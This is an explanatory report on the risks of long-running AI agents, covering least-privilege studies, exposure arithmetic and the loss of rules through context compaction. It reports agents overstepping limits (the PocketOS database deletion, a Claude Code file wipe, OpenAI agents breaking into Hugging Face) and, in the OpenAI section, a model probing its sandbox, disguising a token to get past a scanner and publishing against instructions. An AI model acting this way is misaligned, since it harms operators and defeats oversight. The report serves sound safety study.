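Accounts of the data loss differ because the situation changed. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reported an estimated loss of three months of data, and Techzine reported that the company could not fully restore recent records. ITPro later reported that Railway had recovered the deleted data. PocketOS's customers still had hours of disruption and had to reconstruct bookings by hand. Crane's account is the main source for what the agent did, but Railway confirmed how its deletion worked, even though this reflected badly on the company.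 The agent's widely quoted confession is poor evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards that isn't the real reason for its actions.

Two other reports fit the pattern at PocketOS but are less well confirmed. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported in the Russian security press that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production database with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says in its headline that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. That would be about 466 files a second, too fast for a person watching the screen to intervene.

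The theft of about $40 million from the cryptocurrency platform Step Finance in January 2026 is not evidence of this kind. In the statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance*, the company blamed its executives' compromised devices and did not mention an AI agent.

### When permitted steps break a rule together

Removing one property from the trifecta may also remove the reason for using the agent. A sales agent needs customer records to prepare an offer and email to send it. The company may want to allow both uses but forbid the agent to email confidential records to outsiders.

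*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that ordinary access control cannot enforce such a rule. Access control checks whether an action is on the agent's permitted list, usually without considering what the agent did earlier. If reading the database and sending email are both on the list, it permits both. Only the sequence breaks the rule, so the system has to check each proposed action against the steps before it.

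In this framework, each rule takes four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has completed, the action it proposes, and a record shared across the organization's agents. The rule returns a score from 0 to 1, meant to be the probability that the action would violate the rule. Access control is a special case that ignores the completed steps and the shared record. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the list of permitted actions and 1 otherwise.

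One of their rules is meant to prevent data leaks. The system labels data by sensitivity and remembers the highest level the agent has accessed. When the agent tries to send something outside, the rule divides that level by the maximum. On a scale with a maximum of 4, an agent that has read nothing sensitive scores 0 / 4 = 0. After reading a personnel file marked 3, it scores 3 / 4 = 0.75 for the same email. If a second rule gives the email 0.2, the combined score is:

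1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.80

The operator chooses the scores at which the system lets an action proceed, pauses it for approval or blocks it. If the agent had sent the email before opening the file, the leak rule would have scored 0 at both steps, even though the agent would have used the same permissions.

The shared record matters when the work involves more than one agent. A bank may use one agent to advise on mergers and another to trade shares, and forbid them to exchange information about pending deals. If the advisory agent reads about a deal and then asks the trading agent for help, each may stay within its own permissions. Only a system with records from both agents can catch the violation.

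The sales agent example is enough to show that the argument about access control is sound. But the paper has no experiments to show whether the proposed system works, and all three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which sells a system of this kind. They acknowledge that the proposed system's scores indicate severity and are not calibrated as probabilities. The formula for combining scores also treats the rules as independent, so several rules that react to the same fact can push the total too high. Permission to run code creates a more serious gap, because a system that checks only the agent's steps may treat a script that reads the database and emails the result as a single action.

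A cruder alternative is to ban dangerous combinations of permissions before the task starts. Noyan tested such bans in a simulated company, without the software that selects permissions for each task. In three departments, the bans removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted exposure but blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that a system should enforce combination rules while the agent is running and define permissions more finely. The study supports part of Kaptein and colleagues' case but does not test their system.

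### What experiments show about restricting permissions

An agent may use permissions it doesn't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested this in simulated tasks where a weaker tool was sufficient but a more powerful one was also available. Agents sometimes chose the more powerful tool anyway, or switched to it after a temporary failure. The PocketOS agent also used an unnecessarily powerful credential after something failed.

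Telling an agent how much privilege each tool has helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran 544 of these scenarios on eight models. When tool descriptions included this information, the models chose needlessly powerful tools less often, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant information in the same format did not have this effect. On most models, however, the privilege information mainly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. Training can also help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) used it to reduce uses of excess authority by 6.99 percentage points in a 400-task follow-up study of a small model. Neither approach prevents an agent from using a powerful tool once it chooses to.

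*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) isolates the effect of an enforced limit. An agent run twice, once with broad permissions and once with narrow ones, may choose different actions each time. Hagverdiyev therefore let the model choose once, after it had read text containing a malicious instruction. He then submitted the identical request under a broad credential and under three arrangements that allowed only the actions and resources the task needed. He restored the files, calendars, mail and payment accounts before each replay.

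The experiment used 128 scenarios and five small models, with each model running every scenario ten times. Of the 6,374 valid decisions, 2,054 were requests for something outside the task. The broad credential let 1,649 of these go through, and the rest failed for other reasons. The rate of harmful actions with the broad credential ranged from 8.9% to 37.8% across models, compared with zero under all three narrow arrangements.

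The narrow credentials stopped all 1,649 harmful requests that the broad one let through, and they blocked no legitimate requests. Hagverdiyev notes that a correctly enforced limit should let no harmful requests through. Because he replayed each decision instead of asking the model again, the experiment cannot show whether narrow permissions make a model harder to mislead. He also specified the correct permissions for every task by hand, which a company with thousands of varied tasks cannot easily do.

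A smaller test measured whether agents finished their tasks, which the main experiment did not. It used six banking and calendar tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. Under attack, agents completed the task in 5 of 24 runs with broad permissions and 6 of 24 with narrow ones, while the benchmark recorded 11 successful attacks with broad permissions and none with narrow ones. Without an attack, agents completed the task in 9 of 24 runs with either set of permissions. Narrowing permissions did not visibly reduce task completion, but the model was so weak at the tasks that a moderate reduction would have been hard to detect.

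Noyan studied how well software could choose an agent's permissions, using 600 office tasks labelled with the permissions each one needed and keeping 100 for testing. Restricting agents to the permissions of an employee's role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Having software choose permissions for each task removed 84.4%, but it withheld at least one needed permission from 21% of tasks. A version that used Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose reduced that to 11%, though it granted more unnecessary access. Neither version met the limit of less than 10% that Noyan had set before the experiment for practical use. The 84.4% also includes permissions the software removed by mistake, and no agent attempted the tasks, so it measures reduced access rather than prevented harm.

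*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) also found that restricting an agent can block legitimate work. A fixed set of checks before each action reduced the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 43.6%. With an operating-system sandbox added, 48 of 54 legitimate tasks (88.9%) succeeded, after the researchers corrected five refusals caused by an error in their model of the sandbox. An operator who sets limits this strict should expect some legitimate tasks to fail, and needs a way for the agent to request the permissions it lacks. Otherwise, people may go back to giving it a broad credential.

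An agent with narrow permissions can still misuse the ones it has. During development, Hagverdiyev saw an agent make the same legitimate payment twice. The action and the recipient were both within its limits, which did not take earlier payments into account. To prevent the second payment, the system would have to track the payments already made.

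## Measuring run duration and calculating exposure

The longer an agent works, the more chances it has to cause an incident, even if its permissions are narrow. To count those chances, the assessor has to choose which duration to measure, because a single deployment has several.

### Five lengths of time

Suppose a company starts ten copies of a coding agent at 9 a.m. on Monday, each with its own assignment, and all ten finish at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Each copy asks an engineer a question every four hours and gets an answer within a minute. Each also holds a 90-day token for the code repository and writes notes for later runs.

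| Length of time | In this example | How to measure it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between human inputs | 4 hours | The longest gap between human messages in the log | How long a mistake can continue before a person has a chance to see it |
| Run duration | 24 hours | Start and stop times of one assignment | How far one agent's work can drift from its instructions |
| Agent-hours | 240 | Hours worked, added up over all copies | The number of chances for an incident |
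| Life of credentials | 90 days | Expiry dates in the identity system | How long anyone who holds the credential can use it |
| Life of persistent state | Until someone deletes the notes | Retention settings, and a search of shared storage | How long an old error or a planted instruction can affect new work |

Even though engineers answer the agents every four hours, the company accumulates 240 agent-hours in a day and leaves ten tokens valid for another 89 days. A manager who hears only about the four-hour interval may think the job is closely supervised.

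If a copy waits overnight for an answer, the wait counts toward its run duration but not its agent-hours, because the copy takes no actions during that time. If a copy starts three helper agents that each work for an hour, they add three agent-hours to its own, even if the operator's dashboard shows a single run.

### Why METR's time horizon is a different measure

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely cited durations in AI, measures tasks by how long they take people, and is different from these five durations. METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

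The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes in about 41 minutes.

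An agent can also run for much longer than its time horizon if the work is easy. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that sorts incoming mail for 30 days runs for 720 hours, although each message might take a person two minutes. Its time horizon is some evidence of whether it will sort a message correctly, but not of how many chances it has to forward one to the wrong person.

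The 50% horizon is also not a safe limit for unattended work. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that many deployments need far better than 50% reliability, and that human completion time is a proxy for a task's complexity, not for how long an agent can safely run unattended. A 99% horizon would be more useful, but METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too easy or too few for the best models.

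### Always-on agents

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an always-on agent as one whose behavior depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. The agent must remain identifiable as the same agent across sessions or restarts, keep durable state of its own that can change, and be able to use that state in later actions. An agent that wakes once a day and consults last week's notes is therefore always-on. The paper uses the term "episodic" for an agent that runs continuously but resets all its state between requests.

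Zhu and Cai divide persistence into six kinds:

- Interaction persistence keeps a conversation from one turn to the next.
- Task persistence lets work pause and resume.
- Episodic memory stores observations from earlier encounters.
- Skill persistence keeps procedures the agent has learned.
- Environmental persistence means that the world stays changed when the agent is not looking.
- Authority persistence is standing authority, such as a key that still works after the original interaction.

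An online shop's refund agent, for example, might handle requests day and night, starting each with an empty memory, finishing in about a minute, and using a payment key that never expires. On Zhu and Cai's list, it has environmental persistence, because the refunds stay paid, and authority persistence, because the key stays valid. It has no episodic memory or learned skills, and its interaction persistence ends with each request, so it seems episodic.

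Ding and colleagues' definition leaves this case unclear. They count credentials and permissions as persistent state, so the refund agent has not reset everything, but they also require the state to be the agent's own and open to change, and the shop's engineers issued this key. An assessor will learn more from the six separate entries than from the label. Zhu and Cai also recommend reporting each kind of persistence separately, partly because durable permissions create a different risk from durable memory. For example, a scheduled agent may still have permission to act after the policy behind its task has changed.

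Forgetting each request protects the refund agent from malicious text that could otherwise stay in its memory and affect the next customer's request. But it does little to reduce exposure, because one-minute runs can still add up to 24 agent-hours a day. Forgetting can also cause errors, since a customer who asks twice may get two refunds unless the payment system checks for the earlier one.

If an agent keeps memories, its operator may struggle to undo their effects. Deleting an agent's notes prevents it from using them again, but doesn't reverse what it did after reading them. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified offered any way to roll back decisions that rested on bad state, though they caution that this is not a census of the field.

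### How long agents run in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best public data on the time between human inputs. It measures each turn in interactive Claude Code sessions from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose to over 45 minutes by early January, about 60 times the median.

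As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions manually and interrupt the agent more often. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

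That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing a setting.

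The data have other limits. They cover one company's product, which people use mostly for programming, where users can test the results. A faster model shortens turns without being less autonomous. Claude itself classified the reasons for interruptions, because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions. Customers also build their own agents on Anthropic's models, but the company can't measure how long those agents run because it can't reliably link their separate requests into sessions.

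Anthropic compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, but acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. The comparison adds little support for that conclusion, because an agent working at seven times human speed could use a 42-minute turn to complete a task that takes a person nearly five hours.

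Newer figures are in actions instead of minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, sometimes over 100. Prompts from users whom Claude rated as experts in the task led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. The study excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The longest runs are probably non-interactive, since a scheduled job has no user waiting to take the next turn.

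The clearest figures on total agent-hours are for OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI reports that in June 2026 the top 1% of daily users on its staff often ran more than 60 hours of Codex work in a single day, using several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary account of the company's data, gives 71 hours for the 99th percentile on June 11 and 2.5 hours for the median. Reaching 71 hours in one day requires at least three agents working at once for part of the day. According to the same account, 28.6% of these workers regularly oversee five or more agents at a time. Because they work for the company that makes the agent, they probably use agents more heavily than workers in most offices.

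Data on turns would not measure this kind of exposure. If someone checks each of five agents every ten minutes, the time between human inputs is short, but the agents still accumulate five agent-hours every hour.

### The constant-rate model

Suppose every action has the same probability p of causing an incident, whatever happened in earlier actions. The probability that one action causes no incident is 1 − p, and the probability that n actions all cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability P of at least one incident is therefore:

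P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent causes an average of one incident per 100,000 actions (p = 0.00001) and takes 200 actions an hour, it takes 2,000 actions in a 10-hour run. The probability of at least one incident during that run is P = 1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%.

To use hours instead, let the agent take a actions an hour for t hours, so that n = at. When p is very small, 1 − p is almost equal to exp(−p), and (1 − p)ⁿ is almost equal to exp(−apt). Writing r for ap gives:

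P = 1 − exp(−rt)

Here r is the incident rate, the expected number of incidents per agent-hour. Reliability engineers call this the hazard rate. In this example r = 200 × 0.00001 = 0.002, or one incident every 500 agent-hours on average. This rate is assumed for illustration, not measured.

| Deployment | Agent-hours | Expected incidents (rt) | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for 10 hours | 10 | 0.02 | 2% |
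| One agent for 720 hours | 720 | 1.44 | 76% |
| 100 independent copies for 10 hours | 1,000 | 2 | 86% |

The last row treats 100 copies as one agent working 100 times as long, which is correct only if the copies fail independently.

When rt is small, the probability of at least one incident is almost equal to rt, so doubling the hours roughly doubles the probability. As rt grows, the probability levels off because it cannot exceed 100%. It is 98% at 2,000 agent-hours and almost 100% at 4,000, although the expected number of incidents doubles from four to eight. For large deployments, the assessor should therefore compare expected incidents.

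The model assumes a constant incident rate, so after 700 hours without an incident, the next 10 hours carry the same 2% risk as the first 10. Splitting a 720-hour run into 72 runs of 10 hours therefore leaves the total probability of an incident at 76%. Limiting run duration reduces exposure only if it reduces the total hours, or if the rate would otherwise have risen during a long run.

Hours are only a proxy for the number of actions. If a faster model takes 400 actions an hour with the same p, the hourly rate doubles to 0.004, but the agent may finish the job in half the time and have the same total exposure. An assessor who compares a fast agent with a slow one should count actions.

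The assessor can also calculate a separate rate for each type of action and add them. Suppose an agent makes 199 harmless file reads and one payment an hour, and each payment has a 0.002 probability of causing an incident. The total rate is again 0.002 incidents an hour, but the payments account for all of it. If the operator requires approval for payments, which means one interruption an hour, the agent can read files all day without adding risk.

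### Ord's half-life analysis

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied the same formula, which also describes radioactive decay, to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He reanalyzed METR's results on 170 tasks and found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fitted the data roughly as well as METR's curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under this model, each agent has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

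The model also predicts how the horizon shrinks when a user needs greater reliability. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon would be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, or less than a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

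Ord suggested that a long task is a series of subtasks and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any one of them. If so, agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes. He called the results only suggestive and did not know whether they would apply to other tasks.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about whether AI agents fail at a constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data. In this distribution, the probability of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people, and his estimate was significantly below 1 for every model.

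If Hamilton's curve is right, agents are less reliable on short tasks than their half-lives imply, and more reliable on very long ones. But Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's. At the reliability many businesses need, the estimated horizon depends mostly on which curve the analyst picks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that neither curve can show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because the data come from different tasks of different lengths. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, and the average failure rate will appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. METR's results show how much tasks differ. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the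 tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao's alternative is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as in one run of a two-hour task, since both give it two hours in which to fail. If it succeeds in both one-hour runs more often than that, its failure rate rises during a task.

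In METR's public data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the rate appeared to rise for the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, and for three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison in the newer one. When Zhao compared all pairs of runs but used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten leading models in the newer release showed a clear rise.

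These findings depend on assumptions the data cannot verify, especially that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are harder for agents per minute of human time, the same pattern would appear even without a rising rate during a run. Zhao's objection to the earlier curves is stronger than his evidence that the rate rises. Testing the same task at several lengths would help show whether it does.

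### Task failure and harm

These studies measure how often agents fail to complete tasks, not how often they cause incidents. An agent that can't find a file and reports this has failed without harming anyone. If an agent finishes a sales report but sends a copy to the wrong company, a benchmark that checks only the report would record a success. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while trying to score well on their tasks.

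An assessor therefore cannot derive r from a half-life. The units also differ because Ord's rate is per minute of human working time and r is per hour of the agent's running time. A more capable agent may fail fewer tasks and still cause more incidents if its operator responds by giving it more work and wider access.

In one respect, the constant-rate model suits incidents better than task failures. An agent can correct a faulty line of code and still complete the task, so an early mistake isn't necessarily a failure. An incident such as emailing the wrong person can't be undone, and the model counts the first incident even if the agent later tries to fix it. The assumption that the rate stays the same over time and across deployments is much harder to defend.

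### When the rate changes or differs

If the incident rate changes during a run, the assessor can divide the run into short periods, multiply each period's rate by its length, and add the results. If the total is H, the probability of at least one incident is 1 − exp(−H). For a constant rate r over a run of length t, H equals rt.

The table compares four hypothetical cases. In the last one, the rate differs between deployments, and the probability is for a deployment picked at random.

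| Incident rate per agent-hour | Probability over 10 hours | Probability over 720 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.002 | 2% | 76% |
| Rises steadily from 0.002 to 0.006 over 720 hours | 2% | 94% |
| Falls steadily from 0.002 to zero over 720 hours | 2% | 51% |
| Constant at 0.0002 in half of deployments and 0.0038 in the other half | 2% | 53% |

All four cases look the same over 10 hours, so an operator can learn very little about a month of operation from a short trial, even one that measures the initial rate perfectly.

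An operator should know why the rate changes during a run before choosing a restart schedule, because restarting the agent can lower or raise the probability. If the rate rises during a run and a restart returns it to 0.002, then 72 fresh runs of 10 hours reduce the probability from 94% to 77%. If the rate falls because the agent is learning its surroundings, and a restart erases what it learned, the same schedule raises the probability from 51% to 76%.

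In the mixed case, the average hides the difference between two deployments. Over 720 hours, one has a 13% probability of an incident and the other has a 94% probability. If the assessor can tell them apart, perhaps because one agent can only look up orders and the other can issue refunds, each should have its own rate.

A mixed group can also seem to get safer even if no agent improves. If the operator shuts down each deployment after its first incident, about 93% of the survivors after 720 hours belong to the low-rate half, and the survivors' average rate has fallen from 0.002 to about 0.00045. Extending every survivor's hours because of that lower average would also give the remaining high-rate agents more time to run.

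### Exposure and severity

An agent's authority may matter much more than how long it runs. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, and Zhu and Cai note that a short call to another program may affect a live system at a bank or hospital. A brief run can also do lasting damage, for example by creating a login that works for years.

The constant-rate model counts incidents without regard to their severity, so the assessor also has to estimate the loss from each. Suppose one agent drafts product descriptions for 720 hours, and an incident costs $100 on average. Its expected loss is 1.44 expected incidents × $100 = $144. Another agent can delete the customer database and runs for only 10 hours, but an incident costs $1 million on average. Its expected loss is 0.02 expected incidents × $1,000,000 = $20,000. Ranking the two agents by hours would wrongly make the first look riskier.

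Restricting the database agent's access may also help more than shortening its run. Halving the run to five hours would reduce the expected loss to about $10,000. If the company moved the backups out of the agent's reach and this cut the cost of an incident to $50,000, the expected loss would fall to $1,000 even if the run stayed at ten hours.

Run duration still matters once the company has settled the agent's permissions. If the database agent ran for 720 hours with its original access, its expected loss would be $1.44 million. If the job requires that access, running the agent for fewer hours and running fewer copies are among the few ways left to reduce that loss.

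Rare types of action also accumulate over a long run. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 200 actions an hour would take about 1,150 irreversible actions in 720 hours. Most of them might be appropriate, but any mistakes among them couldn't be undone.

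The severity of some harms also depends on how long an error continues before someone stops it, which may be far shorter than the run. If a billing agent starts sending 20 wrong invoices an hour and a person checks its work every four hours, up to 80 customers may receive one. Checking every half hour lowers that maximum to 10, but neither schedule would have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database.

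## How agents and their supervision change during long runs

The constant-rate model assumes that incidents are as likely in the last hour of a run as in the first. But during a run, an agent may lose its instructions, repeat its own mistakes or find a way around a barrier, and its supervisor may stop watching closely. Some of these changes raise the incident rate, and a few may lower it.

A run can also be long in different ways. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether information lasts from one session to the next. The effects of a long run depend more on these properties than on elapsed time. An agent that files one short report a day for a year has short tasks but may need a long memory, while one that rewrites a large program overnight has a long task and may need no memory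 the next day.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Staff then used the model internally, with limited access and some monitoring.

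Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to submit to a public GitHub page. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the submitted method and used it in their own entries.

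In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner detected an access token and blocked the first attempt. The model then disguised the token to get it past the scanner and gave the user its reason for doing so. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the result would be unacceptable.

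The company paused internal use and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, so it trained this model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model connected to its owner's other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, which was harmless partly by luck because the command timed out. The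 replay could not reproduce every situation exactly, and the model did not always attempt the same thing again.

OpenAI is reporting on itself and gives no number of runs, incidents or false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate whether the incident rate rose with run duration. The company says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but that covers only internal use of this model. OpenAI published the account on July 20, the day it learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack.

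The model in the contest case needed both time and persistence. A thirty-minute limit would have ended the run before the model found the weakness, and earlier models gave up on publishing the result.

### Persistence without a longer assignment

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested persistence separately. Working at NAVER AI Lab, they wrote three office-style tasks that an agent could not complete without breaking a documented rule:

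- In the retention task, the agent had to shrink a store of records below its size limit, which required deleting records under a legal hold.
- In the release task, it had to install new software without the approval the installation needed.
- In the sharing task, it had to send a partner a customer list that included people whose data the privacy policy did not allow it to share.

The agent could always stop and report the problem. The experiment tested three open-weight models (GLM-4.7-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b) and one commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with 48 runs per model in each of six conditions.

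In the first condition, the agent worked alone in an ordinary harness. In the second, the researchers told it to see the task through, and sent up to six reminders if it tried to stop early. In the other four, they kept the instruction and reminders and added a simulated user, who replied whenever the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. No reply mentioned the rule. The silent user's turn stated only that there was no response, the assenting user told the agent to continue, and the trusting user told it to handle the matter. The questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why.

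| Condition | Violations, three open models | Violations, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, ordinary harness | 38.9% | 0% |
| Alone, pressed to persist | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Pressed, silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Pressed, assenting user | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Pressed, trusting user | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Pressed, questioning user | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Across all four models, pressure to persist raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The tasks, tools and models were the same in both conditions, so harder tasks cannot explain the rise. Violations were identified by automatic checks of the final files and databases, not by another model's judgment. The ordinary harness already included an instruction to keep working until the task was complete, so the first row also reflects some pressure to persist.

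The evidence about users is less consistent. The open models broke rules about as often with a trusting user as with no user, and a questioning user brought violations back to roughly the level without added pressure. But violation rates with a silent user were within six percentage points of those with a questioning one. Lee and colleagues write that every model was safest with the questioning user, yet in their figures gpt-oss-20b broke rules slightly less often with the silent user (37.5% against 39.6%). Luna did better with a trusting user than with a silent one.

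Agents committed fewer violations with a user present, even a silent one, than with no user. This may be because every condition with a user also paused the agent for sign-off before its first change to a file or database. The pause did not block violations, but it gave the agent a chance to reconsider.

The researchers also asked agents working alone to keep notes on the basis for each decision. Under the same pressure, this lowered the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4% in the three models they tested, compared with 25.0% when a user questioned the agent. It made no difference for gpt-oss-20b, which wrote the notes but broke the rules as often as before.

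These percentages apply to tasks with no permissible solution, unlike most office work. The users followed scripts, and the researchers used prompts to make the agents persistent, whereas OpenAI's model became persistent through training. Ordinary work still includes some tasks that can't be completed within the rules, and an operator who adds "don't stop until it's done" to a prompt should expect more rule-breaking on those tasks.

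### Lost and compressed instructions

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a run nears that limit, the harness usually has a model summarize the work so far, discards the record and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If a rule appeared only in the discarded text and the summary omits it, the agent no longer has the rule.

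*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in agents rebuilding existing programs from scratch. The task had three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that drops out rarely comes back.

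Models differed widely around this average. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The curve may also exaggerate the trend within a single run. With the smallest token limit, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, so they probably account for most of the later points.

Summaries tend to preserve an agent's goal better than the limits on what it may do. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary omitted 6.2% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building from a half-built feature in its files, but the files don't show that the user asked it not to touch the payment code.

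A missing rule does not always lead to a violation. In the program-building tests, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why they started. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives better evidence that losing a rule causes violations. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was still visible, but after one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs.

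Chen then checked the summaries and found no violations when the rule was kept, compared with a 38% violation rate when it was missing. With one model, GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule to the same summary reduced that to zero. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports similar results across five models, with no violations after summaries that kept the rules and an 87% violation rate after summaries that omitted them. Compaction is therefore dangerous because it can remove rules, and operators can check for this by reading the summaries.

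Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and violations fell when longer ones were allowed. Violations increased much more for company-specific rules than for general safety norms, such as protecting customers' personal data, which models often follow without instruction. They rose by 50 percentage points when the operator put the rule in an ordinary user message, but did not increase when it was in the system message, which many harnesses preserve. Reinserting the rule after every compaction brought violations back to zero.

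Losing a rule may raise the incident rate suddenly. Suppose an agent works for 100 hours at the assumed rate of 0.002 incidents an hour. The probability of at least one incident is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. Now suppose a compaction after 20 hours removes an important rule, and assume the rate then triples to 0.006. The expected number of incidents becomes 20 × 0.002 + 80 × 0.006 = 0.52, and the probability of at least one rises to 1 − exp(−0.52), or about 41%. A ten-hour trial of this agent would end before the compaction, so the operator would have no warning of the higher rate.

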